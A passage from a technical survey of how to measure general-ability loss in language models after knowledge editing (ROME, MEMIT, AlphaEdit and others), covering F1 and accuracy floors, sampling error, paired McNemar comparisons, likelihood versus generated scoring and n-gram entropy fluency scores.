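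A useless model can score well on F1. On a balanced set of 200 items, 100 for each label, a model that answers "yes" to everything has 100 true positives, 100 false positives and no false negatives, so its F1 is 200/300, or 0.67. A model that answers "no" to everything has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. Neither model can tell the two kinds of item apart, and both have an accuracy of 50%.

Cai and colleagues use a class-weighted version, which computes F1 once for each label and averages the results in proportion to how common the labels are:

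$$F_{1,\text{weighted}} = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{n}\cdot\frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

Here n is the number of items and n_c is the number with label c. On the balanced set of 200, the three scores compare as follows.

| Model's answers | Accuracy | F1 for "yes" | Class-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to everything | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "No" to everything | 50% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Coin flips (on average) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
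| 90 "yes" items and 30 "no" items right | 60% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 30 "yes" items and 90 "no" items right | 60% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Neither word, ever | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The floor of the probe can therefore be 0.67, 0.50, 0.33 or zero, depending on how F1 is averaged and what the ruined model outputs. An edit that only shifts a model from favouring "yes" to favouring "no" can cut F1 by 26 points while accuracy stays at 60%. Class weighting removes this fault, but a constant answer still scores 0.33 on balanced items and more on unbalanced ones. If the answer to 67 of 100 items is "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has a class-weighted F1 of 0.54.

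Accuracy has a similar weakness when one answer is more common than the other. Park and Jo report that the diffusion model LLaDA scored 65% on MRPC before editing and 65% after each of six sets of edits. About two thirds of the pairs in the full MRPC dataset are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "yes" could get the same scores. The stable score may still reflect a stable ability, but showing this would require counting the "yes" and "no" answers.

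### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Gupta and colleagues drew four random sets of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and applied each set, one fact at a time, to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. About every 10 edits, they ran the four tasks on balanced subsets of 200 items each. A run of 1,000 edits required about 80,000 prompts, which is why they kept the subsets small.

The editing methods lowered task scores at very different speeds. MEND's F1 fell to zero on all four tasks before 100 edits. Constrained fine-tuning caused a continuous decline with no sudden drop. With ROME, scores fell gradually and then dropped to zero at the collapse. In the set of facts where GPT-J lasted longest, its task scores had fallen well before the collapse.

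A score of zero is worse than guessing, so the collapsed models were probably not choosing labels at all. When asked to continue a sentence about the channel that aired *The Tonight Show*, a collapsed GPT-J wrote "CBS" over and over. A model in that state would not write "positive" or "negative". However, Gupta and colleagues do not say which F1 average they used, and a model that always answered "no" would also score zero on F1 for "yes".

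ROME's edit success stayed near 100% until the collapse, so it gave no warning. The classification tasks did detect the earlier decline, as did locality, which fell steadily from the start.

Gupta and colleagues applied each disabling edit behind ROME's collapse to an unedited model to test whether its effect depended on earlier edits. Each one disabled the model by itself, even though ROME had successfully written the new fact. The paper describes the weight changes from these edits as three orders of magnitude larger than normal, but the average distances per neuron it reports differ by a factor of 409 (3.339 × 10⁻⁴ for disabling edits and 8.156 × 10⁻⁷ for normal ones).

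If one bad edit is enough to collapse a model, the number of edits ROME can make before collapse depends mostly on when that edit comes. Yang and colleagues screened 21,919 facts and found 85 for which a single edit collapses a fresh GPT-J. If these are the same kind of edit as the disabling ones, the first would come after about 255 edits on average in a random order, with a 32% chance of coming within the first 100 and a 2% chance of not coming by 1,000. Gupta and colleagues observed a spread from about 100 edits to about 1,000, which is roughly what this random timing would produce. The spread is therefore weak evidence of how much accumulated change a model can absorb, and the corrected ROME code no longer has the fault that caused most of these cases.

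Gupta and colleagues got a different result with MEMIT when they made 2,000 edits to GPT-J, again one fact at a time. The collapse began near edit 1,400, but the edit that triggered it did not break a fresh model, so the collapse also depended on the earlier edits. The edited layers had moved gradually away from their original weights until that point. Because each fact was a separate update, the 1,400 figure does not apply to MEMIT in batches.

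GPT-J kept its ability on the four tasks for most of this period, while locality declined continuously. The task scores alone would not have revealed the damage until shortly before the model failed. Two-label judgements seem to survive considerable disturbance to stored facts, so stable GLUE scores are weak evidence that further edits are safe.

On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's collapse came later, at around 4,000 edits, but the task scores declined gradually before then. The model lost paraphrase detection long before the collapse. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that single abilities can disappear early. They may be right, but the way F1 is calculated allows another explanation. Paraphrase detection from a few examples is hard even for much larger models. Dream, with seven billion parameters, scored 53% on MRPC in Park and Jo's test before any editing. If GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, had been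 answering "yes" to nearly everything, its F1 would have started near 0.67 without any real skill. A shift towards "no" would then have taken the score to zero without any loss of ability. Accuracy on the same answers would show which explanation is right.

### From four tasks to six

*AlphaEdit* expanded the four tasks to six. Fang and colleagues kept sentiment, paraphrase and acceptability, split entailment into two tasks, RTE and NLI, and added MMLU. They describe all six as GLUE tasks, although MMLU is a separate benchmark of exam questions. AlphaEdit's public code is based on MEMIT and EMMET, according to its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. EMMET is the batch editor from *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, which shares two authors with the Gupta study, so the later set of tasks is related to the earlier one through its code as well as its choice of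 tasks.

Under the same instructions, the program writes 100 facts per batch and runs the tasks after every five batches, or every 500 edits. A collapse can therefore be located only to within 500 edits, whereas Gupta and colleagues could locate one to within about 10.

Papers from 2026 use the same six tasks but score them differently. Park and Jo report accuracy. Cai and colleagues, who edit a separate table of word-sequence embeddings instead of the transformer's own weights, cite AlphaEdit for the tasks and use 100 items per task, a forced choice and class-weighted F1. They note in an appendix that this protocol is their own, not each benchmark's usual one. With a forced choice between two labels, a model that has completely collapsed still gets an F1 of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on balanced items. But Fang and colleagues report that several older editing methods drove all six scores towards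 zero, which would be hard to achieve with a forced choice on four-option MMLU questions. An F1 of 0.35 could therefore mean a collapsed model in one paper and a damaged but working one in another.

The average over the battery also weights skills unevenly. Two of the six tasks test entailment, so that skill makes up a third of the score, while MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects, makes up only a sixth. All six tasks need only a very short answer, so the average doesn't measure the model's ability to write a paragraph.

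An average can also hide a loss on one task when another task improves. In one of Park and Jo's conditions, Dream's NLI score fell from 69% to 62% and its CoLA score rose from 71% to 78%, while the six-task average rose from 70.5% to 71.5%. Cai and colleagues also report the mean of the absolute changes, so that a gain on one task cannot cancel a loss on another. With their editor, most tasks changed little over 5,000 edits, and MRPC lost the most. However, chance alone makes absolute changes positive. If 8 answers out of 100 flip at random on each task, the mean absolute change will be about 2.2 points even though the model has not become worse.

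### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different 200 reviews would have given a different score. For accuracy p on n independent items, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy on 200 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 5.5 percentage points. It is 7.8 points on 100 items and 2.5 on 1,000. Reducing it to one point takes about 6,000 items. The margin for F1 is similar at this level of performance, but it has no equally simple formula.

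Collapse is easy to detect under these conditions, because a fall from 80% to 50% is several times the margin of error. Gradual decline is often harder to detect. If a researcher tested the unedited model on 200 items and the edited model on a different 200, each score would have the 5.5-point margin of error. The margin on their difference would be about 7.8 points, so a true loss of 4 points would usually go unnoticed.

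Averaging six tasks of 100 items each reduces the margin of error somewhat, to 3.2 points at 80% accuracy. But if one task falls by 12 points and the other five hold steady, the average falls by only 2, so it may not reveal a loss that would be plain in that task's own score.

Cai and colleagues compute their edit scores from as many as 2,000 edited facts, and the 95% margins they report are often below one point. The same calculation for a general-ability task with 100 items gives the 7.8-point margin above. Edit scores in this literature are often far more precise than the capability scores in the same paper, which is easy to miss when both are given to one decimal place.

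### Comparing answers item by item

The remedy is to compare results item by item, which requires no extra testing if the researcher keeps each answer. When the researcher uses the same 200 items before and after editing, each item falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, lost (right before, wrong after) or gained (wrong before, right after). Only the lost and gained items affect the change in accuracy. A very easy or very hard item usually has the same result both times, so it adds no noise to the comparison. With two different sets of items, a difference in difficulty could look like a difference between models.

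Suppose 12 answers are lost and 4 gained. Accuracy falls by 8 answers in 200, or 4 points. If editing made no difference to the model's ability, each of the 16 changed answers would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like 16 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{16}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16} = \frac{2\times 2517}{65536} = 0.077$$

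This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The p-value of about 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the 4-point fall could be due to chance. But this does not show that the model is unharmed, because the approximate 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0 to 8 points.

The same 4-point fall can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed:

| Answers lost | Answers gained | Fall in accuracy | Exact p-value |
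|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 points | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 points | 0.08 |
| 30 | 22 | 4 points | 0.33 |

The drop in the first row is hard to explain by chance. In the last row, over a quarter of the answers changed, almost as many from wrong to right as from right to wrong. That model clearly differs from the original, but its true accuracy may be no lower. If a paper reports only the two accuracies, 80% and 76%, readers can't tell these cases apart.

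When about 8% of answers change, a true loss must be close to 6 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it on 200 items, or just under 2 points on 2,000 items. For an editor that is supposed to leave the model intact, the differences of interest are often smaller than both of these.

Cai and colleagues counted newly right and newly wrong answers separately for ZsRE's unrelated questions, where some editors had raised the score above its value before editing. They found that corrections to earlier mistakes had contributed to the rise. The same analysis is possible on GLUE tasks, and Park and Jo's data would allow it because they also kept their test items identical across conditions. If each task had 100 items, Dream's 7-point fall on NLI would have a p-value of 0.016 with 7 answers newly wrong and none newly right, but 0.14 with 12 newly wrong and 5 newly right. It is also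 the largest fall among 36 comparisons for Dream (six tasks under six conditions), and with that many comparisons a p-value near 0.02 will often occur by chance.

F1 is not an average of per-item scores, so researchers can estimate the margin of error for its change with a paired bootstrap. They draw 200 items at random with replacement, keeping each item's answers from before and after editing together, then compute both F1 scores and their difference. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences gives the margin of error.

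When scores on the same 200 items decline over thirty checkpoints in a row, the decline on those items is real, but the thirty results are not thirty independent pieces of evidence about other items. Pairing also doesn't account for the choice of edits. ROME collapsed after 100 edits in one set of facts and after 1,000 in another. The choice of test items did not cause that difference, and a margin of error calculated from test items leaves it out. Measuring this variation takes several runs with different edits, and Gupta and colleagues' four sets are a small number for a quantity that varied tenfold.

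## MMLU, GSM8K and other knowledge and reasoning benchmarks

A GLUE item supplies the text to judge, so a model can answer correctly in one word with little knowledge of the world. Benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K also test knowledge and multi-step reasoning, and are closer to what people use language models for. But their scores depend heavily on how the scoring program extracts the answers, and a weak model can score so low before editing that its score cannot fall further.

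### What the benchmarks ask

| Benchmark | Questions | What the model must do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, with four options | Prefer the right option to the other three | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions about everyday life, with five options | Prefer the right option to the other four | 20% |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 kinds of difficult task, such as working out dates or following objects as people swap them | Keep track of several steps, then choose or write a short answer | Varies by task |
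| TriviaQA | Quiz questions | Write a name, place or date | About 0% |
| Natural Questions | Questions that people typed into Google | Write a short answer | About 0% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems in words, each with two to eight steps | Write the steps in order and reach the right number | About 0% |

MMLU is multiple choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer among the options in the prompt. When a quiz question has no options, the model must produce the answer itself, such as "Lake Baikal". A GSM8K solution may run to 100 tokens or more, and one wrong figure near the start usually makes the rest of the solution wrong.

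The same benchmark can test different abilities in different papers. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses TriviaQA to test factual recall. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test reading comprehension, where the answer comes from a passage in the prompt. Gu and colleagues also include a passage in their Natural Questions prompt, although they call the task open-domain question answering, which usually means the model gets no passage. If editing destroyed a model's stored facts but not its ability to read, a recall test would reveal the loss, but a test that supplies a passage might miss it.

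Papers also differ in how many solved examples they put before each question. Li and colleagues use five for MMLU, eight for GSM8K, seven for CommonsenseQA, three for BBH and none for TriviaQA. A model that retains the knowledge but no longer answers in the expected form is more likely to fail a zero-shot test, which gives no examples.

### Two ways to score an answer

Under likelihood scoring, the model never writes anything. For an MMLU question, the program builds a prompt from the question, the four options labelled A to D and the word "Answer:". It runs the model once and looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. The most probable of the four letters counts as the answer:

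$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{c \,\in\, \{A,B,C,D\}} p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

As with CounterFact's two candidates, the score depends only on which option gets the highest probability. If B is correct, a damaged model still gets the question right when it assigns a probability of 0.99 to a comma, 0.00003 to B and 0.00001 to each of the other letters. When the options are whole sentences, as in HellaSwag, the evaluation program compares the log-probabilities of the full options, often averaged per token.

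In a collapsed model, the preferred letter no longer has anything to do with the question. If the model prefers letter c on a share q_c of the questions, and c is correct on a share r_c, its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{c} q_c\, r_c$$

When each letter is correct equally often, every r_c is 1/4, so the sum is 1/4 however often the model picks each letter. A collapsed model therefore scores about 25% on MMLU, whether it always picks A or picks at random.

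When a benchmark uses generated answers, the model writes text until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Many papers use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. A program then searches the text for an answer, such as a letter for MMLU or the last number for GSM8K, and compares it with the correct answer. Exact match, the usual rule for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, ignores differences such as capitalization and punctuation. If the program finds no answer, the item counts as wrong, so a model that writes only commas scores 0%.

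After 10,000 sequential edits, the models that Li and colleagues tested responded to any input with an empty string or random characters. A model in that state would score zero on every test with generated answers, but likelihood scoring would still give it about 25% on MMLU.

Scoring generated answers can also lower a model's score when it hasn't lost any capability. If the correct answer is "Paris" and an edited model has become wordier and writes "in Paris, France", a strict exact match marks it wrong because of a change in style.

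### Eight tasks without examples

Gu and colleagues tested whether editing harms general abilities by having edited models write answers to eight tasks, all zero-shot.

| Task | Dataset | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K | Share of problems solved |
| Inference | RTE | Accuracy, two labels |
| Open-domain questions | Natural Questions | Exact match |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | BoolQ | Exact match |
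| Choosing the next line of a dialogue | MuTual | Share of correct choices among four |
| Summarizing a chat | SAMSum | ROUGE (overlap in words and phrases with a human summary) |
| Finding names of people, places and organizations | CoNLL03 | F1 |
| Sentiment | SST-2 | Accuracy, two labels |

One study applied KN, MEND, ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and Llama 2 7B, with edits drawn at random from ZsRE. A single KN edit reduced scores on all eight tasks to nearly zero. Guessing would give 50% on the two-label tasks, so the edited models must have stopped giving usable labels.

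ROME damaged the models more slowly. Scores fluctuated but tended to fall over the 10 to 40 edits that Gu and colleagues plotted for each model. They tested MEND and MEMIT with several facts in one update, and in most cases scores were lower with larger batches.

The GSM8K results are hard to interpret because it is unclear how much help the prompt gives the model. The prompt contains the question, the phrase "Let's think step by step", a slot marked "hint" and then a request for the final number. If the hint is the model's own reasoning from an earlier pass, the task tests multi-step arithmetic. If it is the worked solution from the dataset, the model only has to copy the result. The second seems more likely because the plots' scales for GPT-2 XL run to 0.5 or higher, which would be strange for a model that can solve only one or two such problems in a hundred. An axis scale is weak evidence,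 but until someone checks the code, it is better to treat these curves as measuring how well the model follows a solution it has been given.

To explain the losses, Gu and colleagues measured how far ROME had moved the weights of GPT-2 XL. For each entry of the edited matrix, they computed the relative change

$$\delta = \left|\frac{\Delta W}{W}\right|$$

where W is the original weight and ΔW the change. After one edit, 20% of the entries had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value. After 15 edits, 72.8% had. The total absolute change grew about sevenfold, from 9,079 to 63,247. Gu and colleagues concluded that the edits change the weights too much and that the model overfits to the new facts, so it recalls them well but does worse on other tasks.

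The measurements support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They show large weight changes, but a large change can harm a model without causing overfitting. In Anand's experiment, adding random noise to Qwen's weights lowered its MMLU score by 25 points, even though the noise contained no facts to overfit.

RECT, the remedy that Gu and colleagues proposed, keeps only the entries of an update with the largest δ, which is the size of the change relative to the original weight. A change of 0.1 to a weight of 1 has a δ of 0.1 and might be kept, while a change of 0.09 to a weight of 9 has a δ of 0.01 and would probably be dropped. Keeping the top 40% of entries preserved over 94% of edit success and generalization and improved locality. Keeping only 20% could harm the edits. On GPT-2 XL, with up to 20 edits, RECT preserved summarization and question answering better than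 full updates did, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. Gu and colleagues left open whether the method would work for more edits.

### A score below guessing

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran RECT for longer in *ManiEdit*, comparing it and other methods with their own editor. They edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 times in sequence and tested it after every 100 edits. After the first 100, the model's MMLU accuracy had fallen from 70.4% to 9.3% with RECT and to 9.5% with AnyEdit, a method for editing long texts. With either method, the model scored 0.0% on RTE and on MNLI, an inference test with three labels.

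This test was harsher than Gu and colleagues' test. Each edit wrote a long passage instead of a short fact, and RECT was applied to a version of MEMIT adapted to such passages. The result therefore does not show that RECT fails after 100 ordinary edits.

Nor does 9.3% show how much knowledge the model lost. Guessing gives 25%, and even on a sample of only 100 questions, a guesser would get 9 or fewer right less than once in a thousand attempts. Ignorance alone can't explain such a score. The likeliest explanation is that the model often wrote something the scoring program could not read as an answer. Accuracy on generated answers is a product,

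$$\text{accuracy} = v \times a$$

where v is the share of questions with a readable answer and a is the accuracy on those questions. If the model knew as much as before, a would be 0.704, and readable answers to 13% of the questions would produce the score. If it knew nothing and guessed, a would be 0.25 and v would be 37%. Both cases give 9.3%, so the score mixes lost knowledge with lost answer format.

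Counting the readable answers or running likelihood scoring on the same edited model would separate the two. A likelihood-scored result near 70% would mean that the model could still identify the right options and had lost only the format, whereas one near 25% would mean that it had lost both. Either is a failure for someone who wants to use the model, but the distinction matters more when comparing papers. Anand's worst AlphaEdit run, on the same base model, scored 24.5% on MMLU at a perplexity of 1,766. If Anand ranked the options, which would fit that score, then 24.5% and 9.3% could both come from a model that had lost everything.

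With MOSE, another editor in the same comparison, RTE accuracy fell from 81.2% to 45.5% after 200 edits and 4.0% after 500, passing through the level expected from guessing. At 45.5%, the model might have been guessing on nearly every item, or it might have answered 56% of the items as well as before and not answered the rest. At 4.0%, it was clearly no longer choosing between the labels.

### Both floors in one model

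Chen and colleagues compared several benchmarks on models edited with medical knowledge. They started from exam questions that each model had answered wrongly. In their preferred method, the model writes an explanation of the right answer from a reference text, and they then write that explanation into the weights. They applied up to 100 such edits in sequence. The table gives the MEMIT results in per cent. TruthfulQA tests models on questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions.

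| Model (instruction-tuned) | Edits | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 79.2 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 77.9 |
| | 50 | 26.2 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 100 | 25.9 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 70.4 | 49.7 | 33.8 | 64.6 |
| | 50 | 26.2 | 51.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 100 | 26.5 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 80.4 | 64.7 | 32.4 | 81.9 |
| | 50 | 79.5 | 63.4 | 27.7 | 65.9 |
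| | 100 | 77.6 | 56.5 | 21.8 | 1.1 |

By 50 edits, both Llama models had collapsed. Chen and colleagues inspected the output and found unreadable text such as random punctuation. Scores on TriviaQA and GSM8K were zero, and accuracy on HellaSwag, which has four options, was at chance. The 3B model's TruthfulQA score rose by 1.8 points, although the model could no longer write a sentence. Li and colleagues had also seen many editors' scores improve at 100 edits on their safety tests, which included TruthfulQA. They suspected that disruption of the model caused the improvement, and the Llama results make that more plausible.

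Qwen is more informative because it had not collapsed completely. After 100 edits, it had lost under 3 points on HellaSwag and a third of its TriviaQA score, but almost all of its GSM8K score. Li and colleagues' conclusion that editing affects different abilities to roughly the same extent does not hold here, though it may hold for a model that collapses all at once.

The length of a GSM8K solution could account for much of the difference. If a solution takes 150 tokens and any of them can contain an independent, fatal error introduced by editing, the fall from 81.9% to 65.9% would require about one such error per 700 tokens, and the fall to 1.1% would require about one per 35. The higher error rate would lower the TriviaQA score by only 8% if answers were three tokens long. The score actually fell by 33%, so the model had probably also lost some of its recall. These rates are rough because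 real errors are not independent and a model stuck in a loop would also fail GSM8K.

Chen and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT also caused collapse when used to write only the short answers, so the length of the explanations does not fully account for the damage. AlphaEdit did much better with the explanations. Its largest loss on any of the four benchmarks after 100 edits was 6.2 points, on TriviaQA with the 3B model.

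### Baselines that cannot fall

Li and colleagues report that unedited GPT-2 XL scores 0.21 on MMLU and 0.014 on GSM8K. The MMLU score is slightly below chance, and the GSM8K score amounts to about 18 of the 1,319 test problems. If both scores were unchanged after 1,000 edits, that would not show that editing had spared the model's knowledge and arithmetic, because the model showed almost none on these tests before editing.

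A benchmark can reveal a loss only between the unedited score and the floor. Rescaling the score makes this explicit:

$$\text{ability retained} = \frac{s - f}{s_0 - f}$$

The share of measured ability that a model keeps after editing is (s − f)/(s₀ − f), where s is the score after editing, s₀ is the score before and f is the floor. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.2% to 26.2% on HellaSwag, so it kept a third of its raw score, but with a floor of 25% it kept only 2% of the ability the benchmark measured. The formula has no meaning for GPT-2 XL on MMLU, because the score before editing was below the floor and the denominator is negative, so that pair is best left out of a table.

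The benchmark needs to suit the model, because a model that already scores at the floor before editing cannot show a decline. Yang and colleagues reserved MMLU for Llama 2 for this reason. LAMBADA suits GPT-2 XL better, since the unedited model scores 44.6%, which leaves plenty of room to detect a decline. Including a benchmark that starts at the floor in an average only dilutes the losses on the others.

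### The cost of full benchmarks and the price of subsets

The MMLU test set has 14,042 questions. With likelihood scoring, each question takes one pass through the model, and the prompt is usually long if it includes five solved examples. At an assumed speed of 20 questions a second, the whole test takes about 12 minutes. GSM8K has a tenth as many questions, but the model has to write each solution token by token. At 150 tokens per solution, each edited model has to generate about 200,000 tokens.

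Full benchmark runs take too long to repeat after every edit. Running all of MMLU after each of the 21,919 edits that Yang and colleagues screened with perplexity would require about 308 million questions. At the same assumed speed, that would take 178 days for one editing method on one model.

Testing at wide intervals takes much less time. Li and colleagues estimate that 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 7B take about 120 hours on one GPU, or 43 seconds per edit. At that rate, 500 edits take six hours, and following them with a 12-minute test adds about 3% to the running time. When the editor is slow, testing time is a poor reason to skip the full benchmark at the main checkpoints.

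Many papers still use subsets. A random sample of 200 MMLU questions has a margin of error of more than 6 points for a model that scores 70%, by the same formula as for the GLUE tasks. A sample of this size is enough to detect a collapse, but a loss like the 5.5 points that Liu and colleagues report for their own editor after 500 edits could easily go unnoticed. The sentiment and paraphrase tests in the same experiment showed no loss, so it is worth running a knowledge benchmark in full to detect this kind of decline.

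Testing only some of MMLU's subjects, as Yang and colleagues did with four of the 57, can also misstate the average loss, because editing may harm some subjects far more than others. Chen and colleagues found that after 100 medical edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen's accuracy on MMLU's medical subjects had dropped by 28.3%. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.5% on the medical subjects and 3.3% on the others. If editing lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points in six subjects and has no effect on the other 51, the true average loss is 3.2 points, counting all subjects equally. Four subjects chosen at random would include none of the damaged six 63% of the time, and the researcher would find no loss. If they included one, the apparent loss would be 7.5 points. Adding questions from the same four subjects would not correct either error. A sample of the same size drawn from all 57 subjects would give the right answer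 on average, and a researcher who keeps the subject labels can still check whether the losses are concentrated in subjects close to the edited facts.

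## Fluency and repetition scores on generated text

Unlike the benchmarks above, fluency scores rate the edited model's writing itself. They need no answer key, and they can reveal damage that appears only when a model continues from its own mistakes. But the standard fluency score in editing research measures only how repetitive a text is.

### N-gram entropy

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues had each edited model continue prompts about the edited subject, such as "Pierre Curie often collaborated with". They counted how often each pair and each triple of words occurred and computed the entropy of both sets of counts:

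$$H_n = -\sum_k f_n(k)\,\log_2 f_n(k)$$

Here fₙ(k) is the share of the text's n-grams that are the n-gram k. The fluency score is a weighted average of H₂ and H₃.

In one of the paper's samples, an edited model writes about Curie and keeps repeating the word "medicine". A text containing only that word would have one distinct pair, with a share of 1, so its entropy would be log₂ 1, or 0 bits. A text of 101 words in which no pair occurs twice has 100 pairs with a share of 1/100 each, so H₂ is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Its 99 triples are also distinct, so H₃ is log₂ 99, or 6.63 bits.

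The paper's definition does not specify the two weights, but they make almost no difference in these examples. In ordinary prose, pairs such as "of the" recur more often than triples, so H₃ is usually a little higher than H₂. Programs with different weights would therefore give slightly different scores for the same text.

The published numbers are also on a different scale. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 626.6, which cannot be in bits, because an entropy that high would require at least 2⁶²⁶ different n-grams. The paper probably multiplies the entropy by 100. The score would then be 6.27 bits, the entropy of about 77 equally common n-grams, and would fit the values of 4 to 6 that Park and Jo report for the same measure.

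Text length also limits the score. Park and Jo used continuations of 64 tokens, which contain at most 63 pairs, so H₂ could not exceed 5.98 bits even if nothing repeated. Their unedited LLaDA scored 5.37, but this does not show that it is more repetitive than GPT-2 XL, which scored 6.27. A three-word answer has only two pairs and an entropy of one bit, so an edit that makes a model stop earlier can lower the score without causing repetition.

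A text that loops through m different words has about m equally common word pairs, so its entropy is about log₂ m, or 1.6 bits for a three-word loop. Longer loops are much harder to detect. If a model writes a 50-word passage twice, the entropy is 5.6 bits, only one bit less than for 100 words without repetition.

Random words score even higher than good prose, because good prose reuses names and common phrases. If a program draws 101 words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, hardly any pair of adjacent words will occur twice, and the score will be close to the maximum. Shuffling the words of a sensible paragraph would probably raise its score.

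### Scores after single edits

Meng and colleagues calculated the score after single CounterFact edits, each made to a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. The last row of the table is for a version of KE (Knowledge Editor) that Meng and colleagues trained on CounterFact. Like MEND, KE uses a trained network to predict weight changes.

| Editor | N-gram entropy (× 100) | Consistency | Edit success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
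| None (unedited) | 626.6 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| MEND | 624.2 | 34.8 | 99.1 |
| ROME | 621.9 | 41.9 | 100.0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 621.4 | 37.4 | 99.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 607.1 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| KN | 570.4 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| KE, trained on CounterFact | 383.0 | 24.5 | 99.9 |

Entropy scores can reveal repetitive text even when edits succeed. KE successfully edited 99.9% of the facts, but its generated text had an average entropy of 3.83 bits, about the same as a repeating loop of about 14 words. Unconstrained fine-tuning did similar damage to GPT-J, lowering the entropy score from 621.8 to 387.8 with an edit success of 100%.

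An average of 387.8 does not show how many of the texts failed. The average would be the same if every text looped through about 15 words, or if 38% of them repeated a single word and the rest were as varied as before. The 95% margin for this average was ±7.3, compared with ±0.6 for the unedited model, so the damage varied widely from one edit to the next. Publishing the distribution of scores would show how many edits ruined the text.

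The prompts also limit what the score measures, because they all concern the edited subject. A model might repeat itself when writing about Pierre Curie but write normally about bridges. To test general capability, researchers would need to compute the same score on text generated from prompts unrelated to any edit.

Park and Jo also used prompts about edited subjects, but they kept the same 100 prompts as the number of edits grew. After 500, 1,000 and 2,000 edits in one batch, LLaDA's entropy stayed between 5.38 and 5.49 bits. Dream's rose from 4.43 bits to between 4.45 and 4.68. Longer answers or more erratic word choice would also raise entropy, so the rise is not evidence that Dream's writing improved. In one condition with 500 edits, Dream's entropy was 0.22 bits higher than before editing, while its average on the six classification and knowledge tasks was 2.5 points lower.

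### Similarity to reference texts

The ROME paper pairs fluency with a consistency score, which compares the generated text with Wikipedia articles about other subjects for which the new object is correct. For example, if an edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the reference articles are about people who work in medicine.

The comparison uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the text and rare in other texts. Each text becomes a list of word weights, or a vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vector g of the generated text and the vector r of the reference text, multiplied by 100:

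$$\text{consistency} = 100 \cdot \frac{g \cdot r}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

Consistency mainly measures whether an edit worked. It rises from 31.9 to 41.9 after ROME edits because the model uses vocabulary associated with the new fact. A low score can mean that the edit failed, as most KN edits did, or that the text has become repetitive, as with KE.

Badly written text can also get a high consistency score. The vectors ignore word order, so shuffling a text's words leaves its score unchanged. A text that repeats a single word can score well too. If "medicine" has a weight of 0.5 in a reference vector of length 1, a text containing only that word gets a consistency of 50, well above ROME's average.

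### Two edits to GPT-2 XL

Yang and colleagues also computed both scores for the Motion and Vanderbilt edits. They used the ROME paper's code, so the scores are on the same scale as those above.

| Measure | Motion: maker changed from Apple to Microsoft | Vanderbilt University: headquarters moved from Nashville to Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | 1 | 0 |
| Consistency | 69.08 | 43.65 |
| N-gram entropy (× 100) | 612.29 | 642.65 |
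| Perplexity | 6,274.74 | 68.38 |
| PIQA accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | 54.6% | 70.8% |

Consistency and locality are both higher for the Motion edit, which caused the model to collapse, than for the Vanderbilt edit, which left it working. The Motion edit's consistency of 69.08 may mean that the collapsed model was producing words common in articles about Microsoft products, in no sensible order, though Yang and colleagues do not print the text.

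Entropy ranks the two edits correctly, but the difference is too small to be useful. Meng and colleagues give a 95% margin of 0.3 for the unedited model's average over 7,500 records. If that margin is 1.96 standard errors, scores for single records have a standard deviation of about 13. The collapsed model's 612 is then only 1.1 standard deviations below the unedited average of 626.6. If scores are normally distributed, about one record in seven would score that low on an undamaged model, so a cutoff strict enough to reject the Motion edit would produce many false alarms.

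Yang and colleagues chose this one pair of edits to illustrate the problem. It proves that a collapsed model can have normal entropy, but not that this is common.

### Vocabulary entropy and the fault in ROME's code

In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues looked for disabling edits, the single updates that make a model collapse, with a simpler entropy. They generated ten texts from the edited model, pooled them and counted how often each item in the vocabulary occurred. They then normalized the entropy of these counts by the size of the vocabulary. The usual way to do this is to divide by the logarithm of V, the number of items:

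$$H_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{1}{\log V}\sum_{w} p(w)\log p(w)$$

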